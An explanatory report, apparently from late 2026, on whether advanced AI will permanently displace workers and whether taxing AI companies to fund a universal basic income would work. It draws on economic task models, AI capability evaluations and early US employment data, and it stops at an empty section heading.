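# Job Displacement from Advanced AI, and Why Universal Basic Income and Taxes on AI Firms May Fall Short

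## What is the plan to tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income?

Universal basic income, or UBI, is a regular cash payment to every person, whether or not they work and however much money they have. The idea is much older than today's AI. It reached a mass audience in the United States in 2019, when the entrepreneur Andrew Yang ran for the Democratic presidential nomination on a promise of $1,000 a month for every American (Jacobson, 2019, *Andrew Yang’s universal basic income proposal, explained*). Yang proposed it because he expected machines to take jobs faster than workers could find new ones. By 2026 the heads of some of the largest AI companies were making related arguments about their own products, and several also suggested how to fund the payments. They argued that if AI takes over much of the work that people now do for pay, governments should tax the companies that profit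 and share out the proceeds.

### Losing a job to a machine

Suppose a firm employs 100 people to answer customers' questions, each earning $40,000 a year. After paying its suppliers, the firm has $6 million a year left, of which $4 million goes to the staff and $2 million to the owners. The firm then pays an AI company $500,000 a year for a system that can handle half of the questions, and lays off 50 people.

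Those 50 people have experienced job displacement, which means they lost paid work because a machine or program now does the tasks, or units of work, that made up their jobs. The term doesn't specify what happens to them next. Suppose that a year later 30 of them have other jobs, 12 are still looking and 8 have given up. Official statistics count only the 12 as unemployed, because a person has to be looking for work to count. If all 50 had found work quickly, or all 50 had given up, the firm would have added nobody to the unemployment figures. The unemployment rate can therefore be low despite a great deal of displacement, or high because of an ordinary recession that has nothing to do with AI.

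Unemployment figures don't show falling wages. If the 30 who found new jobs now earn $32,000 each, they have lost a fifth of their pay but aren't counted as unemployed. The 50 who stayed may also end up with lower pay, because their employer knows experienced replacements are looking for work.

The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. The support staff used to get $4 million of the firm's $6 million, or two thirds. Now they get $2 million, the firm's owners get $3.5 million and the AI company gets $500,000. If the AI company's fee is nearly all profit, labor's share of the $6 million has fallen to about one third. The labor share can also fall when nobody loses a job. If the firm had kept all 100 people and used the AI to serve more customers, and so had $8 million to divide, the same $4 million in wages would have been half.

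These distinctions matter because governments have to decide what should trigger their response. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, proposed in its *Economic Policy Framework* to use the unemployment rate as the main trigger because it is familiar and regularly measured. The company added that people may keep their jobs while pay, security and quality erode, so governments should also watch wages, the labor share, underemployment and the number of people in the labor force. It sorted its proposals by severity: unemployment of about 5 percent with high job turnover, about 10 percent, and above any historical peak.

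Anthropic also distinguished a temporary shock, after which the labor market settles, from a lasting restructuring, in which demand for human labor stays much lower. If the 50 support workers all find comparable jobs within a year, temporary help is enough. Permanent income support for everyone addresses lasting restructuring, and the argument for it is much weaker if the shock passes.

### What a basic income is, and what it is not

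The Basic Income Earth Network, a charity devoted to the idea, published Hogg (2026), *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*. The network adds to the definition above that the money must be paid periodically, not as a single lump sum, and must go to individuals rather than households.

A negative income tax can have the same effect as a UBI funded by an income tax. The government tops up anyone whose income is below a threshold by a fraction of the gap. With a threshold of $30,000 and a fraction of one half, a person who earns nothing gets $15,000, a person who earns $20,000 gets $5,000, and a person who earns $30,000 gets nothing. Under a UBI of $15,000 funded by a 50 percent tax on all earnings, the person earning $20,000 pays $10,000 in tax and receives $15,000, so they also gain $5,000. In general, if *G* is the payment, *t* the tax rate and *y* a person's earnings,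 each person receives a net transfer of *G* − *ty*, which reaches zero at *y* = *G*/*t*. Anyone earning more than that pays more in tax than they receive.

In practice, a UBI and a negative income tax differ in how the money is paid. A UBI pays everyone first and then recovers much of the money through taxes, so its gross cost (the total paid out) is much larger than its net cost (the total minus what recipients pay back in the taxes that fund it). A negative income tax transfers only the difference between each person's benefit and tax, but the government has to know a person's income before it can pay. Someone who loses a job in March would still receive a UBI in April, whereas a top-up based on an annual tax return might arrive a year later.

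Unemployment insurance covers a narrower group. In the United States it goes to people who have lost a job, for a limited time and in proportion to their old wage, while they look for another. The laid-off support workers would get it, but a graduate whom the firm would have hired if it hadn't bought the AI usually wouldn't. Anthropic proposed monthly payments for people like that graduate. It also suggested that if joblessness lasts for years, benefits should converge toward a common floor, because basing them on old wages becomes harder to defend. An open-ended flat payment to everyone without work would be close to a basic income, except that it would stop when the recipient found a job.

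Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, wrote in a post on April 17, 2026 that federal checks for what he calls a "universal high income" were "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI". Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* reproduced the full two-sentence post, which contains no amount and no tax. In the second sentence, Musk argued that prices will not rise because AI and robots will produce goods and services so much faster than the money supply grows. That reads more like a case for printing the money than for taxing anyone, and he doesn't say who would give something up.

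### The plan as a chain of four claims

Stated in full, the plan depends on four claims:

1. AI removes much of the paid work that people now do, and the work does not come back.
2. The gains go to owners whom a government can identify.
3. Governments can tax those gains, and can raise enough to matter.
4. Cash can replace what wages provided.

Each later section examines one of these links or a possible substitute for it. The plan has a serious problem if any link fails. For example, most of the need for a basic income disappears if displaced workers soon find equally good jobs, and there is no money to pay for one if governments can't tax the gains from AI.

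The claim about identifiable owners gets the least attention but deserves more, as the invented firm shows. The firm saved $2 million in wages. The AI company received $500,000 of that and the firm's own owners kept $1.5 million, so a tax on AI companies alone would miss three quarters of the gain. If rival firms buy the same system and they all cut their prices, the $1.5 million goes to customers and no company has it as profit. Real proportions will vary widely, but nothing guarantees that the money will go to the company that built the model.

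Individual income taxes brought the US government $2.6 trillion in 2025, more than half of its revenue (Angelo, 2026, *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it's time to 'stop taxing labor'*). Much of that comes from wages. The layoffs that would make a basic income necessary would therefore also shrink existing government revenue, and a new tax on AI would have to make up the loss before it could pay for anything else.

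### Who proposes what in 2026

The most discussed statement of the year came in June from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and was more conditional than the headlines suggested. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei first proposed better statistics on displacement, then measures to slow or soften it, such as tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paying job. He proposed long-term income support only if displacement turns out to be large and "permanently drives down the demand for labor." One option he named for that case was a basic income, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax (the tax on profits from selling assets such as shares). He did not define which companies are relevant or specify a tax rate or payment size. Hogg's report opened by describing this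 as a call on governments to tax AI companies to fund a UBI, and mentioned the condition two paragraphs later.

Anthropic's own framework, from the same month, was even more cautious. It listed levies on AI use, higher capital gains taxes and a basic income among the candidates for the worst case, but stated that the company was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for it. Anthropic also said it was willing to pay its fair share. Amodei has been frank that self-interest is involved. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* quoted a January essay in which he warned billionaires that if they did not support a good version of higher taxes on AI wealth, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob".

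Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was for years the technology industry's best-known supporter of basic income. He now believes in it less, according to Weeks in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, because a fixed cash payment "does not get at what we’re really going to need". He prefers "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", where compute means the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. The compute version dates back to at least 2024, when Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* linked the phrase "universal basic compute" to an interview he gave to the *All-In* podcast. The reasoning for collective ownership seems to be that a share of something productive grows with the economy, while a fixed sum does not. The obvious difficulty with compute is that people would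 have to find a buyer for their share before they could use it to pay rent.

OpenAI as a company still supports taxes. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, its April 2026 policy paper, which the news site The Decoder summarized, proposed a public wealth fund that would pay its returns to citizens. It also proposed higher taxes on top earners' capital gains, corporate taxes on "sustained AI-driven returns" and taxes related to automated labor. It left policymakers and AI companies to work out later how to finance the fund, and fairly described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

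In February, Yang forecast that the number of white-collar workers in the United States, about 70 million, would fall by 20 to 50 percent, according to Slashdot's *Andrew Yang Warns AI Will Displace Millions of White-Collar Workers*. In March, Angelo reported, he argued that a government that wants people in work should stop taxing labor and start taxing AI, because taxes discourage whatever they fall on. The swap is ambitious given the $2.6 trillion above, since taxes on AI would have to replace the income tax on wages and fund the payments as well. In August, he proposed $15,000 for families, according to Scripps News' *Andrew Yang proposes $15K for families as AI transforms US economy* (2026). If the money goes to each family and not to each person, it is not strictly a basic income by the charity's definition.

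Two other proposals call for similar payments for different reasons. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, proposed an "AI dividend" in April while running for Congress. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) reported that the payments would start only if AI meaningfully displaces American workers, and that Bores compared the plan to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. The AI Pledge for Humanity, a campaign with more than 1,000 signatories, wants a permanent and unconditional AI dividend. It argues that everybody is owed a return because AI companies built their systems out of everybody's writing, images and publicly funded research. Unlike Bores's plan, the campaign's dividend would be due even if nobody lost a job, though it would still need a tax that works.

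### Who doubts it

Some critics expect no lasting job loss. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued that some 300 years of labor-saving machines have abolished many particular jobs while the total number kept rising, and that people will go on paying for human company and attention whatever machines can do. Its example was translation, which AI has been good at for some time. Prices fell, customers bought more of it, and translators specialized, used the tools or left the trade. On this view a basic income is harmful as well as unnecessary, because it would pay people to stay at home when they most need to look for new work. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei himself has repeated a related argument from the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok, that when AI does 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent expands to fill the working day and the worker becomes far more productive. He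 cautioned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies did. The long record of recovery is good evidence about machines that each replaced a limited range of human skills, but whether it applies to AI depends on how broad a range AI comes to replace.

Others accept that AI may eliminate jobs but think cash payments are not enough. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants to tax AI providers, with a higher rate on AI that big corporations use. He rejected a future in which basic income makes mass unemployment tolerable, and would spend the revenue on creating jobs. In September, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described a similar proposal. The bill would put an excise tax on tokens, the small units of text or data that AI systems process, and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Several people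 sympathetic to the basic income plan share part of this worry. Amodei wrote that people's need for meaning, purpose and agency is "ultimately more important" than providing for them economically, and that policy cannot directly meet that need. Weeks objected to safety nets that technology companies design and run because she thinks they risk replacing democratic citizenship with dependence on a corporation.

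A third doubt is whether the tax could be collected. Zak Kidd, the founder of a technology firm called AskHumans, told Angelo that a tax on AI raises too many practical questions, because once a company has built AI into its work, it is hard to separate what the AI does from what people do. Kidd would instead tax humanoid robots, charging a fee for each task a robot takes over from a human worker. In his example, a hotel that replaces a $28-an-hour housekeeper with a $2-an-hour robot could pay a modest fee and still save money. AI's share of the work would be hard to measure at the invented firm, because its 50 remaining support workers probably use the same AI to draft their replies, and nothing records how much of each reply is theirs. A tax on the firm's profits, or on the AI company's, would avoid that problem, but a large company has some choice over the country where it reports its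 profits.

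## Why might AI reduce the need for workers for good, when earlier machines did not?

The plan's first claim is that AI will permanently remove much of today's paid work. The main evidence against it is the history of earlier machines. Some 41 percent of Americans worked in agriculture in 1900 and less than 2 percent do today, yet permanent mass unemployment never arrived. Richards (2026), in *Why Universal Basic Income Is Still a Bad Idea*, used those figures to accuse supporters of a basic income of the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistake of thinking that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. Richards, who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that people who predict the end of work simply can't imagine the jobs to come. Whether he is right depends on why the farm workers' children and grandchildren found other work.

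### How automation can raise the demand for workers

The usual explanation is the task model that Acemoglu and Restrepo set out in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* (2018). In this model, producing anything takes many tasks. People do some and machines do the rest. Automation means that machines take over a task people used to do.

Imagine an economy that produces $1,000 billion a year through 100 equally valuable tasks, of which people do 70. In the simplest version of the model, each task earns an equal share of that output, so workers get $700 billion. If machines took over 10 more tasks and output stayed the same, people would do only 60 tasks and total wages would drop to $600 billion. Economists call this the displacement effect.

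But output also grows. Firms automate because machines are cheaper, and the savings let the economy produce more. Some of this productivity effect reaches workers, because demand also rises for the 60 things that people still do. If output grows by 10 percent, total wages come to $660 billion, which is still less than before. Output has to grow by about 17 percent for workers to break even. This is why a machine that saves a firm little can be worse for workers than one that saves it a lot. If the customer support firm described earlier had paid $39,000 to replace each $40,000 employee, it would have laid off just as many people and saved only $1,000 on each.

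People also come up with new tasks. Suppose the economy develops 10 that only people can do, and these replace 10 older tasks that machines did. People again do 70 of the 100 tasks and earn $770 billion of the $1,100 billion. Acemoglu and Restrepo considered this reinstatement effect the more powerful force working against automation. The effect fits the farm story. Cheaper food left people with money for other things, many of which, such as software and physical therapy, required work that tractors could not do.

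The model doesn't guarantee that new tasks will arrive fast enough to offset displacement. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) used industry data to study why employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades. They attributed the slowdown to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, slower productivity growth and a weaker reinstatement effect. The reinstatement effect, which had created new work for the descendants of farm workers, had therefore already weakened before ChatGPT was released.

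### When machines can do the new tasks too

If AI can do new tasks as soon as people think of them, workers lose the reinstatement effect. Their wages then depend on whether output grows fast enough to make up for the tasks they lose, and the fewer tasks they have left, the more growth each further loss requires. In the imaginary economy, when human tasks fall from 60 to 50, output must rise 20 percent to keep wages from falling, but when they fall from 20 to 10, it must double.

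*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives a reason to think AI might permanently reduce the need for workers. It divides jobs into operations much smaller than anything in a job description. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, looked new when it appeared, but it consists of deciding what you want, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before. If new jobs only recombine old operations, an AI that can do every operation can do every new job. One weak point is that the AI must also string thousands of operations together over days or weeks without losing track of the goal, which is harder than doing each one.

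In Korinek and Suh's model, everyone who wants to work has work to do and the economy can keep growing, but the work may pay badly. This argument therefore doesn't commit the lump-of-labor fallacy, which is to assume that there is a fixed amount of work. That criticism is fair when applied to forecasts that count the jobs AI could do and simply subtract them from today's total.

### What happens to pay when compute can do everything

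*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers an extreme case. Restrepo, who teaches at Yale and sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, starts from two premises. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines in economic terms as the ability to do every kind of useful work, including physical work, with some finite amount of compute, however expensive. The second is that the economy's stock of compute keeps growing without limit.

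He then separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it. His likely examples include producing energy, feeding people, making deliveries and advancing science. Work is supplementary if its amount and its price can both stay bounded while the economy grows forever. He suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

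AI eventually takes on all bottleneck work. Suppose, for example, that only people made deliveries. The number of people is roughly fixed, so the number of deliveries would be too, while everything that ran on compute kept growing. Deliveries would become more and more expensive until automating them was worth the cost of the compute. This would always happen eventually, because AGI is assumed to be able to do any job with a finite amount of compute.

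People may go on making deliveries alongside the machines, but the machines no longer make them more valuable. Before AGI, labor and compute multiply each other. If output is proportional to the square root of compute times labor, for example, doubling the compute raises what each worker adds by 41 percent. Once compute can do all of the bottleneck work, the two simply add up. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck and all workers have the same skill, output is

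*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *cH*)

where *Q* is the amount of compute, *H* is the number of workers, *c* is the compute needed to copy one worker, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. With many skills, each has its own *c*, which is the compute needed for the most demanding task those workers can do.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and compute is measured by the number of workers it could replace. Suppose also that copying one worker uses compute that would otherwise produce $50,000 a year.

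| Compute, in worker equivalents | Output | Total wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | $5 million | 50% |
| 1,000 | $55 million | $5 million | 9% |
| 10,000 | $505 million | $5 million | 1% |

Every worker earns $50,000 in every row. Employers won't pay more, because $50,000 buys enough compute to do the same work. They will pay that much because hiring a worker frees up compute that can earn $50,000 elsewhere. As compute grows, output grows but wages don't, so labor's share of output falls toward zero.

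This ceiling also applies to supplementary work, some of which employers leave to people only as long as they cost less than the compute would. Restrepo's explanation is that so many workers are available for this work that their low wages make automating it a waste of compute. Workers could therefore keep their jobs but never get another real raise. The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, leaves out the effect on wages, and Restrepo himself calls it only an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work might never be automated.

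A mild version of this already exists in the market for AI. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that many tasks aren't valuable enough to justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable public models. A cheaper model might still do those tasks for less than a person would charge, so Fable 5.2's price does little to protect the people who do them now.

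Many economists would first object by citing comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo made famous. A country that is better at everything still gains by concentrating on what it does best and buying the rest, so people should always have something to sell to AI. Restrepo agrees that people would concentrate on the work that saves the most compute. Suppose AI needs 1 unit of compute to replicate an hour of bookkeeping and 100 units to replicate an hour of nursing, so people should work as nurses. If a unit of compute earns 50 cents elsewhere, an hour of nursing is worth at most $50, the value of the compute it saves. If compute becomes so plentiful that a unit earns only 10 cents, the same hour is worth at most $10.

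Restrepo also points out that comparative advantage doesn't require both sides to specialize. When one country is far larger than its trading partner, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative prices. A vast "country" of AI systems would do both bookkeeping and nursing, so the cost of an AI nurse would limit what a human nurse could charge. Comparative advantage means people would still have useful work to do, but that work might not pay enough to live on.

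### A shrinking share is not the same as poverty

In the table, the labor share falls from 50 percent to 1 percent and nobody's wage changes. Restrepo proves that, in his model, total wages after AGI are at least as high as before. Suppose 1 percent of workers, with a typical mix of skills, moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way. Together they would earn what they used to earn. A competitive economy already arranges production so that no such move can raise output, so those workers must add at least that much to output where they are. This result applies only to total wages, so some workers can lose while others gain.

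It also depends on people and compute being the only scarce resources. The zone without AI would need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid it for both. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that even if it didn't, the sum of wages and income from land would still rise. But a worker who owns no land could still be worse off, because the gains could go to landowners.

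A bigger problem is that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy in which compute does no work at all. In *Discussion*, a published response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) pointed out that it is unclear whether workers would gain by moving to full automation from today's partly automated economy. They also doubted that workers would keep receiving the full value of what they produce if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

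How soon might the labor share have to fall? Restrepo derives an upper limit: it can't exceed people's part of the economy's total computing capacity, counting brains as well as machines. He puts today's machines at about 10²¹ operations a second and one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains at the low figure come to 8 × 10²⁵, or 80,000 times as much as all the machines. The upper limit on the labor share is therefore

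8 × 10²⁵ / (8 × 10²⁵ + 10²¹) ≈ 99.999%

The actual share in Korinek and Suh's starting data is 66 percent, so the limit has no effect for now. Lichtenberg mistakenly gave 10¹⁸, the figure for a single human brain, as the figure for all human brains combined. That error would make the machines a thousand times larger than humanity and the limit about 0.1 percent.

Computing capacity would have to grow 80,000-fold, or about 16 doublings, for the limit to fall to one half. With the high figure for the brain, it would take about 23 doublings. By Restrepo's numbers, capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, doubling every 2.7 years. At that pace, the limit would reach one half in roughly 44 to 62 years. If capacity doubled every year, it would take 16 to 23 years.

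These dates are uncertain, because a program may need far less compute than a brain to do the same job. Korinek and Suh note that adding two numbers takes a computer one operation, while a person's brain may use the equivalent of billions. If better programs cut the compute needed to do a worker's job by a factor of 1,000, the wait would be shorter by the time compute takes to double about ten times. Restrepo's most dramatic comparison uses a capacity of 10⁵⁴ operations a second, an estimate for the very long run that is irrelevant to policy this century.

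### How wages could collapse on the way

The labor share can fall long before Restrepo's limit forces it to, and wages can fall with it. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines take over tasks in order of how much compute they require, starting with the least. The tasks are complements, meaning that more of one makes the others more valuable. Workers earn a premium as long as labor is scarcer in the human-only tasks than capital (machines, computers and buildings) is in the automated ones.

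If there is enough capital to do the work of ten people for every worker, the premium disappears when machines can do 10/11, or about 91 percent, of tasks. After that there are too many people for the remaining tasks, so some must compete directly with machines, and wages drop to the cost of using a machine for the same work. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, with strongly complementary tasks, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 percent, starting when machines can do 83 percent. Because wages rise for most of this process, healthy wages today are fairly weak evidence about wages later.

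The illustration holds the amount of capital fixed. In reality, automation makes investment more profitable, and more capital makes the remaining human work more valuable. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. If there are always some tasks that only humans can do, wages depend on how quickly the fraction of such tasks shrinks. With the paper's illustrative numbers, faster automation speeds up wage growth as long as that fraction shrinks by less than 9 percent a year. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow in the long run, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 percent, investment can't keep up and wages end at the machine level.

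Korinek and Suh simulated four cases:

- When the fraction of human-only tasks shrinks by 1 percent a year, output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages roughly keep pace, much as they have for the past century.
- When machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete.
- When machines can do everything within 5 years, the collapse comes after about 3.
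- When AI automates many tasks quickly but a long tail of hard ones remains, wages collapse and then start to recover around year 9, once there is enough capital to make labor scarce again.

With the paper's starting values, full automation lowers the wage from about 1.4 to 0.5, a fall of nearly two thirds. Output then grows by 18 percent a year while the wage stays at 0.5. This is compatible with Restrepo's result, because 0.5 is also the wage in Korinek and Suh's model when there is no automation. In both models, full automation leaves workers no worse off than they would be with none. But Korinek and Suh show how far the wage can fall below its level under partial automation, which is the gap that worried Thompson and colleagues.

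The representative household in Korinek and Suh's model owns all the capital, so it gets richer even as its wages collapse. Real households own very unequal amounts of capital, and those that live on wages would bear the loss. Even in the case where wages recover, they would go through a long and painful version of what Anthropic called a temporary shock.

Two additions to the model have opposite effects on wages, and nobody knows which would matter more. If minerals or some other resource in fixed supply account for 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years and fall to the machine level after 25, even when automation is slow. If AI also speeds up research, everything becomes more productive and wages rise along with other incomes.

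In Restrepo's account, the transition depends on what holds automation back. If compute is scarce, employers automate gradually, total wages rise throughout and people have time to move between tasks. If compute is plentiful but better programs are lacking, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay. Pay falls most when AI becomes able to do the last task that a group of workers could still get paid for, because they have no other task to move to.

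Until then, such workers may do very well. Lichtenberg reported that construction workers on data centers earn about $81,800 a year on average, 32 percent more than those on other projects. That fits Restrepo's account of people whose work is necessary for the AI boom and can't yet be automated, although ordinary shortages of skilled labor would also raise their pay.

### Work that machines can't copy, or that people won't buy from them

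All of this assumes that a finite amount of compute can replace any worker. Restrepo defends the assumption using a therapist as an example. An AI might lack the human touch, but it could also know its patient perfectly, never tire and be available at any hour. For medicine, he makes a strong argument by asking whether parents would keep a sick child from a vastly better AI doctor because they prefer a human one.

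The argument that AI could permanently replace workers is much weaker for sport. Thompson and colleagues doubt that any amount of compute could replace athletes, because spectators pay to see human struggle. Korinek and Suh similarly suggest that a society might choose to keep human priests and judges even if machines could do the work. They find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible.

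Physical work might resist automation for a different reason. Moravec's paradox is that computers find some things people do effortlessly, such as walking over rough ground, much harder than mathematics. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds a physical bottleneck to Restrepo's model that no amount of compute can automate. If physical work receives a constant fraction of spending, the labor share settles at that fraction instead of falling to zero. This result comes entirely from making the cost of automating one task infinite. Bara describes the change as dropping Restrepo's assumption that all tasks cost the same to automate, but the costs in Restrepo's model already differ from task to task.

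If automating some work takes an enormous but finite amount of compute, the labor share still goes to zero, only later. In Bara's numerical example, machines can do all of the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all of the physical work after 92, and labor gets half of income in between. The 92 years shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because it depends on Bara's assumptions that compute grows by about 22 percent a year and that the workforce is about 500,000 people. If compute doubled every year, the 92 years would fall to 27. With a thousand times as many workers and compute growing at the original rate, both dates would come 35 years later.

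The same mathematics applies to athletes and plumbers, because what matters is the total amount people spend on things that only people can provide. Suppose this ends up at 10 percent of all spending in an economy that has grown twentyfold. Workers would then receive twice today's entire output, which is three times what they receive now if the labor share is about two thirds. Thompson and colleagues note that people shift their spending toward health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. This shift seems to be the best reason to doubt that the labor share would fall to zero. But the argument depends on tastes that nobody has been able to test, because people have never had a choice between human services and AI ones that were clearly better.

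Cost could also delay automation long after it becomes technically possible. Thompson and colleagues cite research on computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. They also show that ordinary computer processors have been improving more slowly. Performance per dollar rose 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004, but only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013.

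According to their figures, however, better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. Slower progress in chips therefore need not slow progress in AI, at least until algorithms reach limits of their own.

### How close AI is in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model can complete half the time. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling about every four months, a rate that would turn a one-day horizon into an eight-day horizon within a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the evidence in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI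 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Long tasks test whether an AI can string many small operations together, which bears directly on Korinek and Suh's argument about new jobs.

But most jobs are unlike these tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and time horizons across all economically valuable work probably differ by several orders of magnitude. METR also compares the AI with someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, because an experienced employee would often finish much faster.

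Models do worse at work that requires judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which is much easier when a computer can check them.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on work closer to a real job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards the group applies to people. Like the staff, the models had to gather context and use tools. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026)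 reported results for six models in November. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met its standard for employees.

A score of 65 percent doesn't mean that Epoch could do without 65 percent of its staff. Somebody has to find the errors in a report before fixing them, and finding them takes much of the same expertise as writing the report. As long as that is true, AI makes the expert more productive, and the task model's productivity effect can raise demand for the expert's work.

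Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He acknowledged that this definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, all of which Restrepo's premise includes.

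## What do the job figures show so far?

By the start of December 2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate in November was 4.0 percent, or 6.9 million people, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). The mildest of the three cases in Anthropic's policy framework starts at a higher unemployment rate, about 5 percent.

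Hiring looks much weaker. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) also reports that the government lowered its job counts for September and October by 78,000. Hourly pay rose 3.0 percent over the year while prices rose nearly 4 percent, so an hour's pay bought slightly less than it had a year earlier.

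Unemployment can stay low while employment is flat if the workforce has stopped growing. If 200,000 people retire in a month and 200,000 others start work, total employment stays the same and nobody has to be unemployed. Bill Adams, chief US economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, gave this kind of explanation, citing an aging workforce and lower immigration. AI might be holding down hiring too, but researchers can't separate these causes using national totals, so they look for AI's effect by comparing jobs that AI can do with jobs it can't.

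### Young workers in exposed jobs

An occupation's exposure to AI is how much of its work AI could do or already does. High exposure doesn't necessarily lead to job loss, because a tool that does half of a person's tasks may make that person more valuable to employers.

The best-known study of exposure to AI is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. It uses monthly records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew about 10 percent. Employment of young workers in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than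 if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three.

The study's headline figure of 19 percent is the gap in young workers' employment between more and less exposed jobs, not the share of young workers in exposed jobs who were laid off. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

Employment of older workers in the same occupations grew, by about 10 percent for those aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement.

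Firms seem to have reduced their number of young workers by hiring fewer of them. Since 2022, young people in jobs exposed to AI have become less likely to leave or lose those jobs. The person typically affected is therefore someone who was never hired, like the graduate in the hypothetical support firm example.

Using Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the declines in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to the AI. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly work alongside it, as the task model would lead us to expect. Base pay has barely changed so far.

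Government records show a similar decline. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, compared industries within each state and found that hiring of people aged 22 to 24 dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release in the industries most exposed to AI. Over the next ten quarters, employment of this age group fell by 12.4 percent in those industries and held steady in less exposed ones. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because it is measured against a smaller workforce. An industry that hires 22 people when it employs 88 has the same hiring rate as one that hires 25 when it employs 100.

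Job postings suggest that employers are changing what jobs involve as well as how many workers they seek. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to identify the tasks in 9.4 million US job postings and judge which ones AI could speed up. The average posting became less exposed to AI after mid-2023. About half of the decline came from employers advertising fewer of the exposed jobs, and about 40 percent came from rewriting the jobs they still advertised. The rewriting could be an early form of the reinstatement effect, although a posting shows only what an employer asked for.

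### The missing white-collar jobs

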